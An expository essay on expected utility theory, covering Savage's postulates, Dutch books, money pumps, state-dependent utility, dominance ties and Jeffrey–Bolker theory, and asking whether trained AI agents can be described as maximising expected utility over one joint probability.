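# Whether expected utility maximisation over one joint probability fits learned AI agents

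## What does the expected-utility model say about an agent?

Expected utility theory is the standard formal account of choice under uncertainty. It describes an agent using a probability for each thing that might happen and a number, called the utility, for how much the agent values each outcome. The agent picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. In *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma traces the idea to gambling. Pascal and Fermat worked with expected sums of money, and in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, partly because the same sum means less to someone who is already rich. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the rule from axioms about preferences. Ten years later the statistician Leonard Savage derived the probabilities from preferences as well.

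Much reasoning about advanced artificial intelligence assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. But developers do not write beliefs and goals into today's AI systems. Training produces their behaviour, and nobody can simply look up a probability or a utility inside them. We need to know what the theory requires before we can judge whether it fits such a learned agent.

### States, acts and strategies

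A *state* of the world describes everything relevant that lies outside the agent's control. An *outcome* describes everything the agent cares about in what results. An *act*, in Savage's theory, is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. If P(s) is the probability of state s and u the utility function, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(s) · u(A(s)), summed over all states s.

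In Thoma's example, an agent chooses between a year on a boat and a year at home. The year at sea has utility 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not. The year at home has utility 100 either way. If there is an even chance that the boat is seaworthy, going to sea has an expected utility of 0.5 · 200 + 0.5 · 20 = 110, so it is the better choice under the theory.

That is a single choice. Most agents of interest observe something, act, observe again and act again. A *strategy* is a full plan for this: it settles what to do after each possible history of observations. Write a complete history h as o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on, with observations o and actions a, and write σ for the strategy. The probability of the history is then a product,

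P(h | σ) = P(o₁) · σ(a₁ | o₁) · P(o₂ | o₁, a₁) · σ(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂) · …

and the expected utility of the strategy is

EU(σ) = Σ P(h | σ) · u(h), summed over all histories h.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a fuller version of this formula that includes hidden states of the world, which the agent never sees directly. The P factors come from the agent's beliefs, the σ factors from its strategy, and u from its utilities. This three-way split is the Savage decomposition. If the strategy is deterministic, every σ factor is 0 or 1, and the whole strategy counts as one act in Savage's sense, because the strategy and the state together determine the outcome.

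### Why the joint probability matters

Suppose an agent must decide whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow, and will know by then whether it rained today. Carrying the umbrella lowers utility by 1, and getting wet lowers it by 4. The agent's joint probability is one distribution over all combinations of today's and tomorrow's weather. The table gives the probability of each combination and the utility of three strategies in each case.

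| Rain | Probability | Carry only if it rains today | Always carry | Never carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both days | 0.3 | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Today only | 0.1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tomorrow only | 0.1 | −4 | −1 | −4 |
| Neither day | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Expected utility** | | **−0.8** | **−1** | **−1.6** |

The conditional plan, which is to carry the umbrella tomorrow only if it rains today, has the highest expected utility. Getting wet is four times as bad as carrying the umbrella, so carrying it is better whenever the chance of rain exceeds 1/4. The chance of rain tomorrow is 0.3/0.4, or 75%, if it rains today, and 0.1/0.6, or about 17%, if it doesn't.

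If each day's chance of rain stays at 0.4 but the two days are independent, the four probabilities become 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.36. "Always carry" still scores −1 and "never carry" still scores −1.6, because both depend only on tomorrow's chance of rain. The conditional plan's score drops to −1.36, so "always carry" is now best.

The two cases differ only in how rain on one day is related to rain on the next. With the chance of rain held at 0.4 on each day, the probability of rain on both days, q, determines the rest of the table, and the conditional plan scores 4q − 2. It beats "always carry" exactly when q is above 0.25. If q is below 0.1, rain today makes a dry tomorrow more likely, and the best plan is to carry the umbrella only after a dry day. An agent that knew the chance of rain on each day but not q could not tell which of these plans to follow.

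The number of entries in a joint probability also grows very fast. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* considers a robot with beliefs about just 50 logically independent propositions. The probabilities of the individual propositions do not determine the probabilities of their combinations, so a full table needs an entry for each of 2⁵⁰ possible worlds, more than a quadrillion. Histories raise the same problem, since 100 possible states at each of ten moments give 10²⁰ sequences. Engineers therefore use shortcuts such as the Markov assumption, which says that each state depends only on the state just before it. Under that assumption, a starting distribution and the transition probabilities from one moment to the next are enough. No physical agent stores one joint probability as a list. If an agent has one, it must be in some compressed form from which the entries follow.

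### Where utilities come from

The numbers −1 and −4 look arbitrary. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how preferences can fix them. They considered an agent that compares lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities, and imposed four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
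- *Continuity*: tiny changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. Results of this form are called representation theorems.

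The proof constructs the utility function by assigning utility 1 to the best outcome (dry, no umbrella) and 0 to the worst (wet). It then uses the lottery between these two that the agent finds exactly as good as carrying the umbrella for sure. For the agent in the example, that lottery offers a 75% chance of the best outcome, so carrying the umbrella has utility 0.75. Multiplying these utilities by 4 and subtracting 4 gives the earlier values of 0, −1 and −4. This rescaling represents the same preferences, because the theorem fixes utilities only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant.

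A ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine which act maximises expected utility, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If the utilities are 10 for staying dry without an umbrella, 5 for staying dry with one and 0 for getting wet, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4.

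Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the probabilities as given and derives only the utilities, whereas Savage's derives both from preferences among acts. The difference matters when people haven't agreed on the odds. In *Ramsey and Savage*, another textbook chapter, a roommate compares a bet on a fair die with a bet on a Duke victory, and the die bet has the larger prize. If he prefers the die bet, he may think Duke's chances are poor, or he may need the larger prize.

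### How a learned agent comes about

A language model begins as a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the numbers to lower the network's average surprise at real text, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. As Levine points out, multiplying these probabilities token by token yields a distribution over whole texts. This joint distribution covers texts, so it reflects how often people write that it will rain, which is different from how likely it is to rain.

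Developers then train the network further to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, and sometimes to have a particular character. Many also use reinforcement learning, for instance on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

The expected-utility model yields a *policy*, which *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines as a function from everything the AI receives as input to probabilities over its decisions. A policy therefore has the same form as a strategy. The open question is whether beliefs and utilities produce it.

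An agent's choices can fit the expected-utility model without the agent storing the model's probabilities. A small reinforcement learner might meet the correlated weather thousands of times, with a reward of −1 for carrying an umbrella and −4 for getting wet. "Carry only if it rained" averages −0.8 per round, better than any other plan, so training will tend to settle on it. The finished policy may consist of two entries, one for rain and one for dry weather, with no 0.3 stored anywhere. Agents also don't automatically pursue the reward they are trained to maximise. Levine notes that they often fail to adopt it as their effective utility function, especially where deployment differs from training.

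### Three claims about an agent

"This agent maximises expected utility" can mean three things, and people often slide from one to another.

The *as-if* claim is that the agent's choices maximise expected utility under some probability function and some utility function. It concerns only the choices. Savage presented his theory this way, and Thoma calls such readings constructivist. On these readings, probabilities and utilities are a convenient summary of preferences, so an agent whose preferences break the axioms has neither.

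Without further restrictions, the claim that an agent maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Any behaviour maximises this function, whatever the agent believes. Redescribing outcomes has a similar effect. Someone who prefers b to a, c to b and a to c violates transitivity, but the preferences are no longer cyclic if "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" count as different outcomes. The claim can be tested only if the observer first decides which outcomes count as the same, then looks for one probability function and one utility function that fit many choices and predict new ones. If an agent carries its umbrella when the chance of rain is 30% but leaves it behind when the chance is 40%, and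 nothing else has changed, that is evidence against the claim.

The *normative* claim is that an agent ought to maximise expected utility. Behaviour cannot settle this claim, because even though people often depart from the theory's predictions, that leaves open how they should decide, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. An agent may also satisfy the norm without calculating. If simple rules of thumb lead to better choices than trying to calculate expected utility, the norm implies that the agent should use them. The claim has to be judged by argument about whether the axioms are reasonable and whether agents that break them do worse by their own standards. Two constructions dominate that debate.

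A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together lose the agent money whatever happens. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its negation to degree 0.51. It will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent spends $1.02 to receive $1.

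A *money pump* exploits an agent's preferences rather than its probabilities. It is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Suppose an agent prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap it prefers. It starts with an apple, swaps it for a pear, then the pear for an orange, then the orange for an apple. It has an apple again but is three cents poorer. Researchers disagree about how much such constructions prove about capable agents.

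The *mechanistic* claim, that the agent contains separate beliefs and utilities which produce its choices, is much stronger than the as-if claim. As *Bounded Rationality* stresses, the principle of maximising expected utility concerns which acts an agent chooses, not how it chooses them, and habit can produce the same acts. The two-entry umbrella policy fits the as-if description but contains no probabilities or utilities. Conversely, an agent could store all four probabilities and the utilities and still carry the umbrella every day, because it picks the plan with the least bad worst case.

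Interventions are the natural way to test whether an agent has beliefs separate from its utilities. If an agent with a separate belief about the weather is told that the weather has changed and the days are now independent, it should switch to "always carry" at once and adjust its other plans that depend on the weather. The two-entry policy would stay the same until someone retrained it. Inspecting the network's internals could also help. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* assumes that an internal model guides the AI, and defines the AI's beliefs as probabilistic statements derived from that model. For any given system, that assumption also needs evidence.

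A record of ordinary choices is weaker evidence, because many combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same behaviour. An agent that always carries its umbrella may believe that each day's weather is independent and assign getting wet a disutility of 4. Or it may accept the correlated forecast and assign getting wet a disutility of 7, so that even a 17% chance of rain justifies the umbrella. Side bets would show which beliefs the agent holds. After a dry day, and with stakes small enough that utility is roughly linear in money, an agent that believes in independence would pay up to 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, while one that accepts the correlated forecast would pay only about 17 cents.

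## How does Savage derive beliefs and utilities from choices?

Side bets can show what an agent believes about tomorrow's weather. Savage (1972) based his theory on this idea in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. He didn't want to rely on introspection, so an agent's preferences have to be observable, at least in principle, from the acts it would choose.

In one of Savage's examples, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

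| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

Each row is an act in Savage's sense. A cook who uses the saucer may think the egg is quite likely to be rotten, or may hardly mind washing up. To tell these explanations apart, Savage assumes that the agent has orderly preferences over a much larger range of acts.

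### The seven postulates

- P1, *complete ordering*: preferences among acts are complete and transitive, as von Neumann and Morgenstern required for lotteries. The cook, for instance, can rank the bowl, the saucer and the bin, possibly with ties.
- P2, the *sure-thing principle*: where two acts have the same outcomes, those outcomes don't affect which act the agent prefers. If two raffle tickets pay the same in dry weather, raising that shared prize doesn't change which ticket the agent would rather have.
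- P3, *stable tastes*: learning that some event has happened doesn't change how the agent ranks outcomes. An agent that prefers a dollar to nothing still does on learning that it will rain.
- P4, *stable bets*: which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize. If it would stake a dollar on rain rather than snow, it would stake a penny the same way.
- P5, *non-triviality*: the agent prefers some outcome to another, such as staying dry to getting wet.
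- P6, *small events*: if the agent prefers one act to another, we can divide the world into finitely many events so unlikely that changing the outcomes on any one of them leaves the preference as it was. An agent that would rather bet on rain than on snow still would if the rain bet failed whenever a coin landed heads thirty times in a row.
- P7, *comparison with each outcome*: if the agent likes an act at least as much as every outcome another act could yield, it likes it at least as much as that other act, and likewise in reverse. Someone who would rather keep $10 than have any of a raffle's prizes has no reason to pay $10 for a ticket.

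Savage defended the transitivity in P1 by comparing it with logic. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt much as he did on finding a contradiction in his beliefs, and he easily reversed one of the preferences. His case for completeness was weaker. He considered allowing pairs of acts that the agent can't compare, which would fit the feeling of being undecided, but guessed that this was "a blind alley" that would make the theory much less powerful. He added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the question. He thus gave a reason of convenience for assuming completeness, but no argument that an agent with gaps in its preferences is irrational.

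To motivate P2, Savage describes a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, or if he knew that the Democrat would, so he should buy without knowing which. Baccelli and Hartmann point out that Savage left this principle informal and used it to motivate several postulates. P2 avoids the word "know", which Savage would have had to define. It also gives meaning to a preference *given* an event. Savage compares two acts given rain by making their outcomes the same in dry weather and seeing which act the agent prefers. P2 guarantees that this preference doesn't depend on what the shared outcomes are.

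The businessman's reasoning works only if his choice has no effect on the election. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) explicitly assumes that neither the menu of acts nor the decision alters the state of the world. Without this assumption, a student could argue that she shouldn't study because she will be happier not having studied whether she passes or fails, even though studying affects whether she passes. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory, a rival to Savage's, drops the assumption.

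Many people's choices break P2. The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous case, which a draw from 100 numbered tickets can illustrate.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

People often prefer A to B but D to C, which violates P2. C and D are A and B with the shared prize in the last column removed, so P2 requires an agent that prefers A to B to prefer C to D. People also violate P2 in Ellsberg's problem, where they avoid bets with unknown odds. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) recounts that Savage's own answers to Allais were inconsistent, and that he revised them until they were consistent.

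*On rereading Savage* (2021) argues that Savage had no rational basis for the revision. It also finds a conflict with P6, because people who dislike risk can react strongly to a small chance of getting nothing. But P6 requires only that some division of the world be fine enough, and a division into 100 tickets may be too coarse.

Savage regarded his postulates as "a crude and shallow empirical theory" of how people decide, and used them mainly to check his own decisions for consistency. Shafer (1986) replies in *Savage Revisited* that the normative argument for the postulates can't be separated from the facts, because it relies on assumptions that research has refuted.

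### From bets to probabilities to utilities

Savage first uses bets to rank events by probability. Suppose someone has just taken a brown egg and a white egg from the icebox. We ask the person to pick one, and offer a dollar if it turns out to be good. We also promise to replace both eggs with good ones either way, so that only the dollar is at stake. If the person picks the brown egg, Savage concludes that the person considers it more likely to be good. P4 ensures that the person would pick the same egg for a different prize. Savage admitted that people may change their guess when the prize rises from a penny to a dollar, because a penny isn't worth much thought. He dealt with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort.

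P1 to P5 guarantee that the resulting ranking of events has the properties a ranking by probability should have. It is complete and transitive, and no event ranks below an impossible one. If two events don't overlap with a third, adding the third to both leaves their order unchanged.

P6 lets us turn the ranking into numerical probabilities by dividing the world into as many nearly equally probable events as we like. Ten tosses of a coin that the agent considers fair have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose the agent would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on any 409 of these sequences, but would rather bet on any 410 of them than on rain. Its probability of rain lies between 409/1,024 and 410/1,024, or about 0.4. More tosses narrow the interval. Savage proves that the fractions converge for every event and that only one assignment of probabilities fits the ranking.

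The same method works for combinations of events. If the agent ranks "rain today and tomorrow" between 307 and 308 sequences, that combination has a probability of about 0.3. Since Savage counts every set of states as an event, the result is one joint probability over everything the states describe. Probabilities conditional on rain today follow from bets that are called off if it doesn't rain today.

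Once the probabilities are derived, every act with finitely many outcomes amounts to a lottery. Savage shows that the agent's preferences among these lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so their theorem provides the utilities. P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

Suppose the cook's utilities are 1 for a six-egg omelet, 0.95 for the same with a saucer to wash, 0.75 for a five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash, and 0 for a ruined omelet. If p is the probability that the egg is rotten, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 1 − p, and breaking it into the saucer has 0.95 − 0.2p. The saucer is better when p exceeds 1/16. For a cook who barely minds washing up, with 0.99 and 0.79 in place of 0.95 and 0.75, the threshold drops to 1/80. The single choice doesn't determine this threshold, but the additional preferences do, because they fix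 the utilities.

In the form given in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), Savage's theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy P1 to P7 if and only if there are a probability P on the events and a bounded utility function u such that

the agent prefers f to g exactly when EU(f) > EU(g).

P is unique, and u is unique up to the same rescaling as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The uniqueness of P depends on P5, which rules out indifference among all acts. An agent that was indifferent among all acts would fit every probability equally well. The axioms also imply that u is bounded, which Savage learned only after the first edition of his book.

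P has two other properties that matter later. Any event can be split into two parts that divide its probability in any proportion, so there must be infinitely many states. P is also *finitely additive*, which means the probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities, but this need not hold for infinitely many events.

The theorem doesn't require the probabilities to be accurate. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* notes that quite arbitrary probabilities are compatible with the axioms. Binmore gives the example of a gambler who feels lucky at roulette. If her bets are consistent, they satisfy the postulates just as well as the bets of someone who goes by the true odds.

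### Impossible acts and whole life plans

The theorem requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes. The omelet problem has two states and six outcomes, so there are 6² = 36 functions, but the cook can carry out only three. One of the others yields a six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is rotten and destroys five good eggs if it is fresh. P1 requires the cook to rank this act even though nobody could perform it.

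*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* defends the requirement by arguing that adding hypothetical acts doesn't force the agent to change its original preferences. That may justify the mathematics, but it doesn't help an observer, who sees a learned agent choose only among available acts. To single out one probability, the theorem needs preferences that the agent never gets to express. Tests of the theory on finite data have to allow for this.

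Because a whole strategy counts as one act, the acts must also cover the agent's whole future. Taken to its conclusion, this means the agent chooses only once in its life, by comparing how every possible plan for living would turn out in every possible state of the world.

Savage associated this view with the proverb "look before you leap", and he called its extreme form "utterly ridiculous" because no human could do anything like it. We cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess this way. The opposing proverb is "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Savage reconciled the two by applying the first only within a *small world*, a problem simple enough for the agent to survey in advance.

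Savage's example is Jones, who can spend $1,000 on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. Owning the convertible is an outcome in this small world, but an act with uncertain results in the *grand world*, which leaves out nothing relevant. The convertible's value to Jones depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, whether his family stays healthy and whether prices rise. Savage could not state rules for choosing a good small world and believed the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience.

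Binmore takes this as a strict limit on where the theory applies. On his reading, a person reaches consistent preferences by comparing and revising their own gut reactions, including their reactions to anything they might later learn. They can finish this process in advance only in a small world. In a large world, they will meet surprises whose implications they had not examined, and may then have good reason to change their mind in ways that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new information, doesn't allow.

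Savage's text is a little less restrictive. He kept the grand decision as the ideal and thought that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. Binmore also says that a game is a small world almost by definition, whereas Savage gave chess as an example of a problem too big to plan in full. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, a world is small if you can feasibly always "look before you leap", so a world's size depends on the agent's capacity as well as on the problem.

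Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, argues that using expected utility theory restricts AI systems to narrow applications, which are small worlds. He thinks worries about alignment (whether a system does what it should without causing harm) may be somewhat less urgent there. This is plausible for systems whose designers write down the states, outcomes and utilities. But nobody writes these down for a language model, and people still give such models open-ended tasks. If Savage's theory suits only small worlds, it may describe language models badly, but that would not confine them to small worlds or make them safe.

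### When utility varies with the state

Savage's probability is unique only on the assumption that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Take two states with probability 0.5 each and a utility function u. Now change the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, and multiply u by 0.625 in the first state and by 2.5 in the second. An act that yields x in the first state and y in the second has the expected utility

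0.8 · 0.625 · u(x) + 0.2 · 2.5 · u(y) = 0.5 · u(x) + 0.5 · u(y),

which is what it was before. The two descriptions rank all acts in exactly the same way, so no choice or bet can distinguish them. Any other pair of positive probabilities would also work, with suitable multipliers.

Suppose an agent regards an even-money bet on rain as exactly fair. It may consider rain and dry weather equally likely, or it may give rain a 20% chance but value money four times as much on a wet day, when it needs a taxi. The postulates allow the second possibility. Multiplying all the utilities in a state by one positive number leaves the ranking of outcomes in that state unchanged, so P3 still holds. P4 also holds, because the multiplier affects large and small prizes in the same proportion.

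Savage ran into this problem in his own analysis of small worlds. Let P be the grand-world probability, and let h and g be two small-world outcomes, such as receiving a dollar and receiving nothing. Savage showed that bets in the small world give an event B the probability

Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where E(h − g | B) is the average utility the dollar adds if B happens, and E(h − g) is the average it adds overall. If rain has a 20% chance, and the dollar is worth 4 on a wet day and 1 on a dry day, it is worth 0.2 · 4 + 0.8 · 1 = 1.6 on average. Q(rain) is therefore 0.8/1.6 = 0.5. The small world can satisfy every postulate and still yield the wrong probability. Savage had a name, *pseudo-microcosm*, for a small world that satisfies the postulates without necessarily matching the grand world's probabilities and utilities.

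Describing outcomes more finely is the obvious remedy, and Savage used it to defend P3. In his example, someone going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. The person prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket on learning that the picnic won't be near water. Savage's answer is that a refreshing swim with friends is an outcome, but owning a suit isn't really one.

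We could treat "a dollar on a wet day" and "a dollar on a dry day" as different outcomes in the same way, but the agent would then need preferences about even more impossible acts, such as one that yields "a dollar on a wet day" when the weather is dry. Sometimes a practical arrangement avoids the problem. For example, the promise to replace both eggs stops the state of the eggs from mattering in its own right. Otherwise, anyone who infers a learned agent's beliefs from its bets needs a separate reason to think that the prize is worth the same to the agent in every state.

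### Ties with a better act

One act *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every state and strictly better throughout some event with positive probability. Li (2026), in *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts EU Maxima*, reports a proof, joint with Jingni Yang, that an agent can satisfy all seven postulates without always preferring the dominating act. The result concerns outcomes on a continuous scale, such as sums of money. If there are countably many states (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), every agent that satisfies the postulates is indifferent between some act and another that dominates it.

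The proof uses the fact that, under Savage's probability, any event can be split in any proportion. A single state has no smaller parts except the empty set, so it must have probability zero. All the states together have probability 1. An act that pays 1/n dollars in state n pays more in every state than an act that always pays nothing.

For any number N, states 1 to N together have probability zero, and in all later states the payment is at most 1/(N + 1). The payments therefore add at most u(1/(N + 1)) − u(0) to expected utility. If u has no jump at zero, this bound shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the payments add nothing. If u jumps at zero, the proof uses a different starting sum where u has no jump. Such a sum always exists, because an increasing function has at most countably many jumps.

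For uncountably many states, such as the points on a line, the proof needs an additional assumption from set theory, the axiom of constructibility.

Economists had known of such ties for decades. Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, gave an example in which an agent is willing to exchange an act for one that is certain to turn out worse. He also showed that this cannot happen when the acts have finitely many outcomes.

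Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, used a "uniform" probability on the whole numbers. The even numbers have probability 1/2, the multiples of seven have 1/7, and every finite set has zero. An act that pays 1/n in state n therefore ties with one that pays 1/(n + 1). Stinchcombe remarked that any finitely additive probability that can divide the states into arbitrarily improbable events would also work, so the countable case was already close to general. Li mainly states the result as a theorem about all agents that satisfy Savage's postulates and extends it to uncountably many states.

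Stinchcombe did not think that these ties involve much dominance, because the two acts differ by less than any given positive sum with probability 1. He considered a money pump from the same source more serious, and credited it to work by Adams in 1962. Suppose that exactly one of the events 1, 2, 3 and so on must happen, and that the agent gives event n the probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. These probabilities add up to only 1/2, which finite additivity allows.

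For each n, we offer the agent 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars in exchange for a promise to pay 75 cents if event n happens. Each bet is favourable by the agent's own probabilities, and so is any finite collection of them. But if the agent accepts them all, it receives 50 cents in total and pays 75 cents whichever event happens.

*Countable additivity*, which requires probabilities to add up over infinite lists of separate events as well as finite ones, removes both problems. But Savage's probability can't have this property if there are countably many states and every set of states is an event. Each state would have probability zero, so the total would be zero rather than one. A related obstacle arises with a continuum of states. Liu reports in *Countable Additivity, Idealization, and Conceptual Realism* that Savage didn't require countable additivity because the ordinary measure of length has a finitely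 additive extension to all sets of points on the line, but no countably additive one.

The usual fix is therefore to count only some sets of states as events and to restrict acts to match. The agent then has no probability for the remaining sets. Stinchcombe points out that changing a permitted act in a single state always gives another permitted act, so the restriction never limits what an act can yield in any one state. He adds that the construction doesn't need all sets of states, as Savage himself indicated.

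Li objects that the repair undermines the claim that coherence dictates preferences over all possible strategies. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) lists other ways to block the tie, including an explicit dominance axiom and restrictions on the acts, outcomes or states. Li describes the implications for AI alignment as speculative, and the direct practical risk looks small because a digital system can distinguish only finitely many outcomes. For acts with finitely many outcomes, Wakker's result guarantees that an agent satisfying the postulates prefers the dominating act. But an argument that an agent will never settle for a dominated act needs a further premise if it otherwise relies on Savage's postulates alone.

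## Can one probability cover the agent's own choices and calculations?

In Savage's theory, the agent has a probability for every event, but events concern only what lies outside the agent's control. A probability over "all future events" would also have to cover the agent's own acts, the results of calculations it hasn't yet done, and the behaviour of others who are trying to predict it.

The formula for the expected utility of a strategy doesn't require the agent to have beliefs about what it will do. Its σ factors, the probabilities of acts, come from whichever strategy the agent is evaluating.

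### Betting on one's own choice

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that an agent should have no probabilities for the options it is choosing between. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues for this with a bet. Suppose you can have red or white wine, and you prefer red. Someone offers you a ticket that pays $10 if you choose red. At any price below $10, you do best to buy the ticket and choose red, which gets you both the better wine and a profit. You would therefore pay up to $10 for the ticket. If betting rates measure probabilities, you are certain that you will choose red.

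Levi thinks this certainty would make principles of rational choice pointless. An agent that is certain it won't choose white no longer regards white as a serious possibility. The options it regards as open are then exactly the ones the principles recommend, so the principles never rule any of them out. He avoids this by denying that the deliberating agent has probabilities for its own choices.

His position is less extreme than his title suggests. He says that neither he nor Spohn considers these probabilities incoherent as such. An agent could assign them, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon" in its deliberation. He also doesn't object to probabilities for other people's choices, or for an agent's own choices when it isn't deliberating about them.

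The bet in this argument also changes the belief it is supposed to measure. If a bet on white paid enough, you would take it and drink white. Rabinowicz (2002) explains in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* that your willingness to bet on an option depends on the bet's net gain and how much you already like the option, rather than on the odds. Spohn and Levi conclude that betting rates for one's own options make no sense as probabilities. One could equally conclude that bets are a bad way to measure this belief, and Rabinowicz criticises the argument.

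*Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Hájek 2016) raises further objections. People who are deliberating are uncertain about what they will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. They can also compare how likely their options are. Someone choosing a drink can judge that red wine is more likely than red wine followed by port, and that both are more likely than a shot of petrol. And someone who had a probability this morning for tonight's choice would have to lose it when they began to deliberate and regain it when they finished, without any evidence to justify either change.

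An agent with no probability for its own choice also lacks probabilities for events that depend on that choice. Suppose there is a 40% chance of rain, whatever the agent does, and the agent will get wet if and only if it rains and the agent has left its umbrella at home. The probability of getting wet is then 0.4 times the probability of leaving the umbrella, so an agent with no probability for leaving the umbrella has none for getting wet. In Hájek's example, you have a twin who will choose as you do, so if you have no probability for your own choice, you can't have one for your twin's.

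Hájek also rejects a step in Levi's argument. You can be certain you will choose rationally without knowing which choice is rational, because you may still be working it out. Until you finish, options that will turn out to be bad remain serious possibilities. Levi's argument therefore works best for an agent that sees the result of every calculation immediately.

Philosophers still disagree about the thesis. Liu and Price defend a version of it, which they explain by how we access our own present states of mind. In *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) derives Levi's and Spohn's rules from a ban on circularity like the one Russell used against the logical paradoxes. But if an agent's probabilities for its own choices are merely useless, as Levi says, a theory may include them as long as they don't affect what the agent chooses.

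### Acts and states in one algebra

The theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker does include them. "I carry the umbrella" and "it rains" are both propositions, and the agent has a probability and a *desirability* for each. The desirability of a proposition measures how welcome the news would be that it is true. If A and B can't both be true and have positive probability, then

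Des(A or B) = [P(A) · Des(A) + P(B) · Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Dividing an act A into the cases in which different states s hold gives

Des(A) = Σ P(s | A) · Des(A and s), summed over all states s.

In the umbrella example, this formula gives the same values as expected utility did, −1 for carrying the umbrella and −1.6 for leaving it. The values are the same whether the agent thinks it is 1% or 99% likely to carry the umbrella, because the formula uses only probabilities *given* the act. An act's own probability affects the comparison only if it is zero, because the probabilities given that act are then undefined.

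The theory allows acts to affect states, so it also handles the student deciding whether to study. Suppose passing has a utility of 10, the effort of studying subtracts 1, and studying raises her chance of passing from 50% to 90%. Studying then has a desirability of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and not studying has a desirability of 0.5 × 10 = 5.

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory doesn't need Savage's impossible acts either, because the agent ranks only propositions. But the agent's preferences then reveal less about its beliefs. The following two descriptions fit the same preferences.

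| | Dry tomorrow | Wet tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| First description: probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First description: desirability | 1 | −1 |
| Second description: probability | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Second description: desirability | 2/3 | −2 |

To check this, assume that desirability depends only on whether the weather is dry or wet. Take any proposition that covers a share x of the dry possibilities and a share y of the wet ones. Its desirability is (x − y)/(x + y) in the first description and 2(x − y)/(3x + y) in the second. Both expressions fall as the ratio of y to x rises, so the two descriptions rank all propositions in the same order. But the agent considers dry weather as likely as wet in the first description, and three times as likely in the second.

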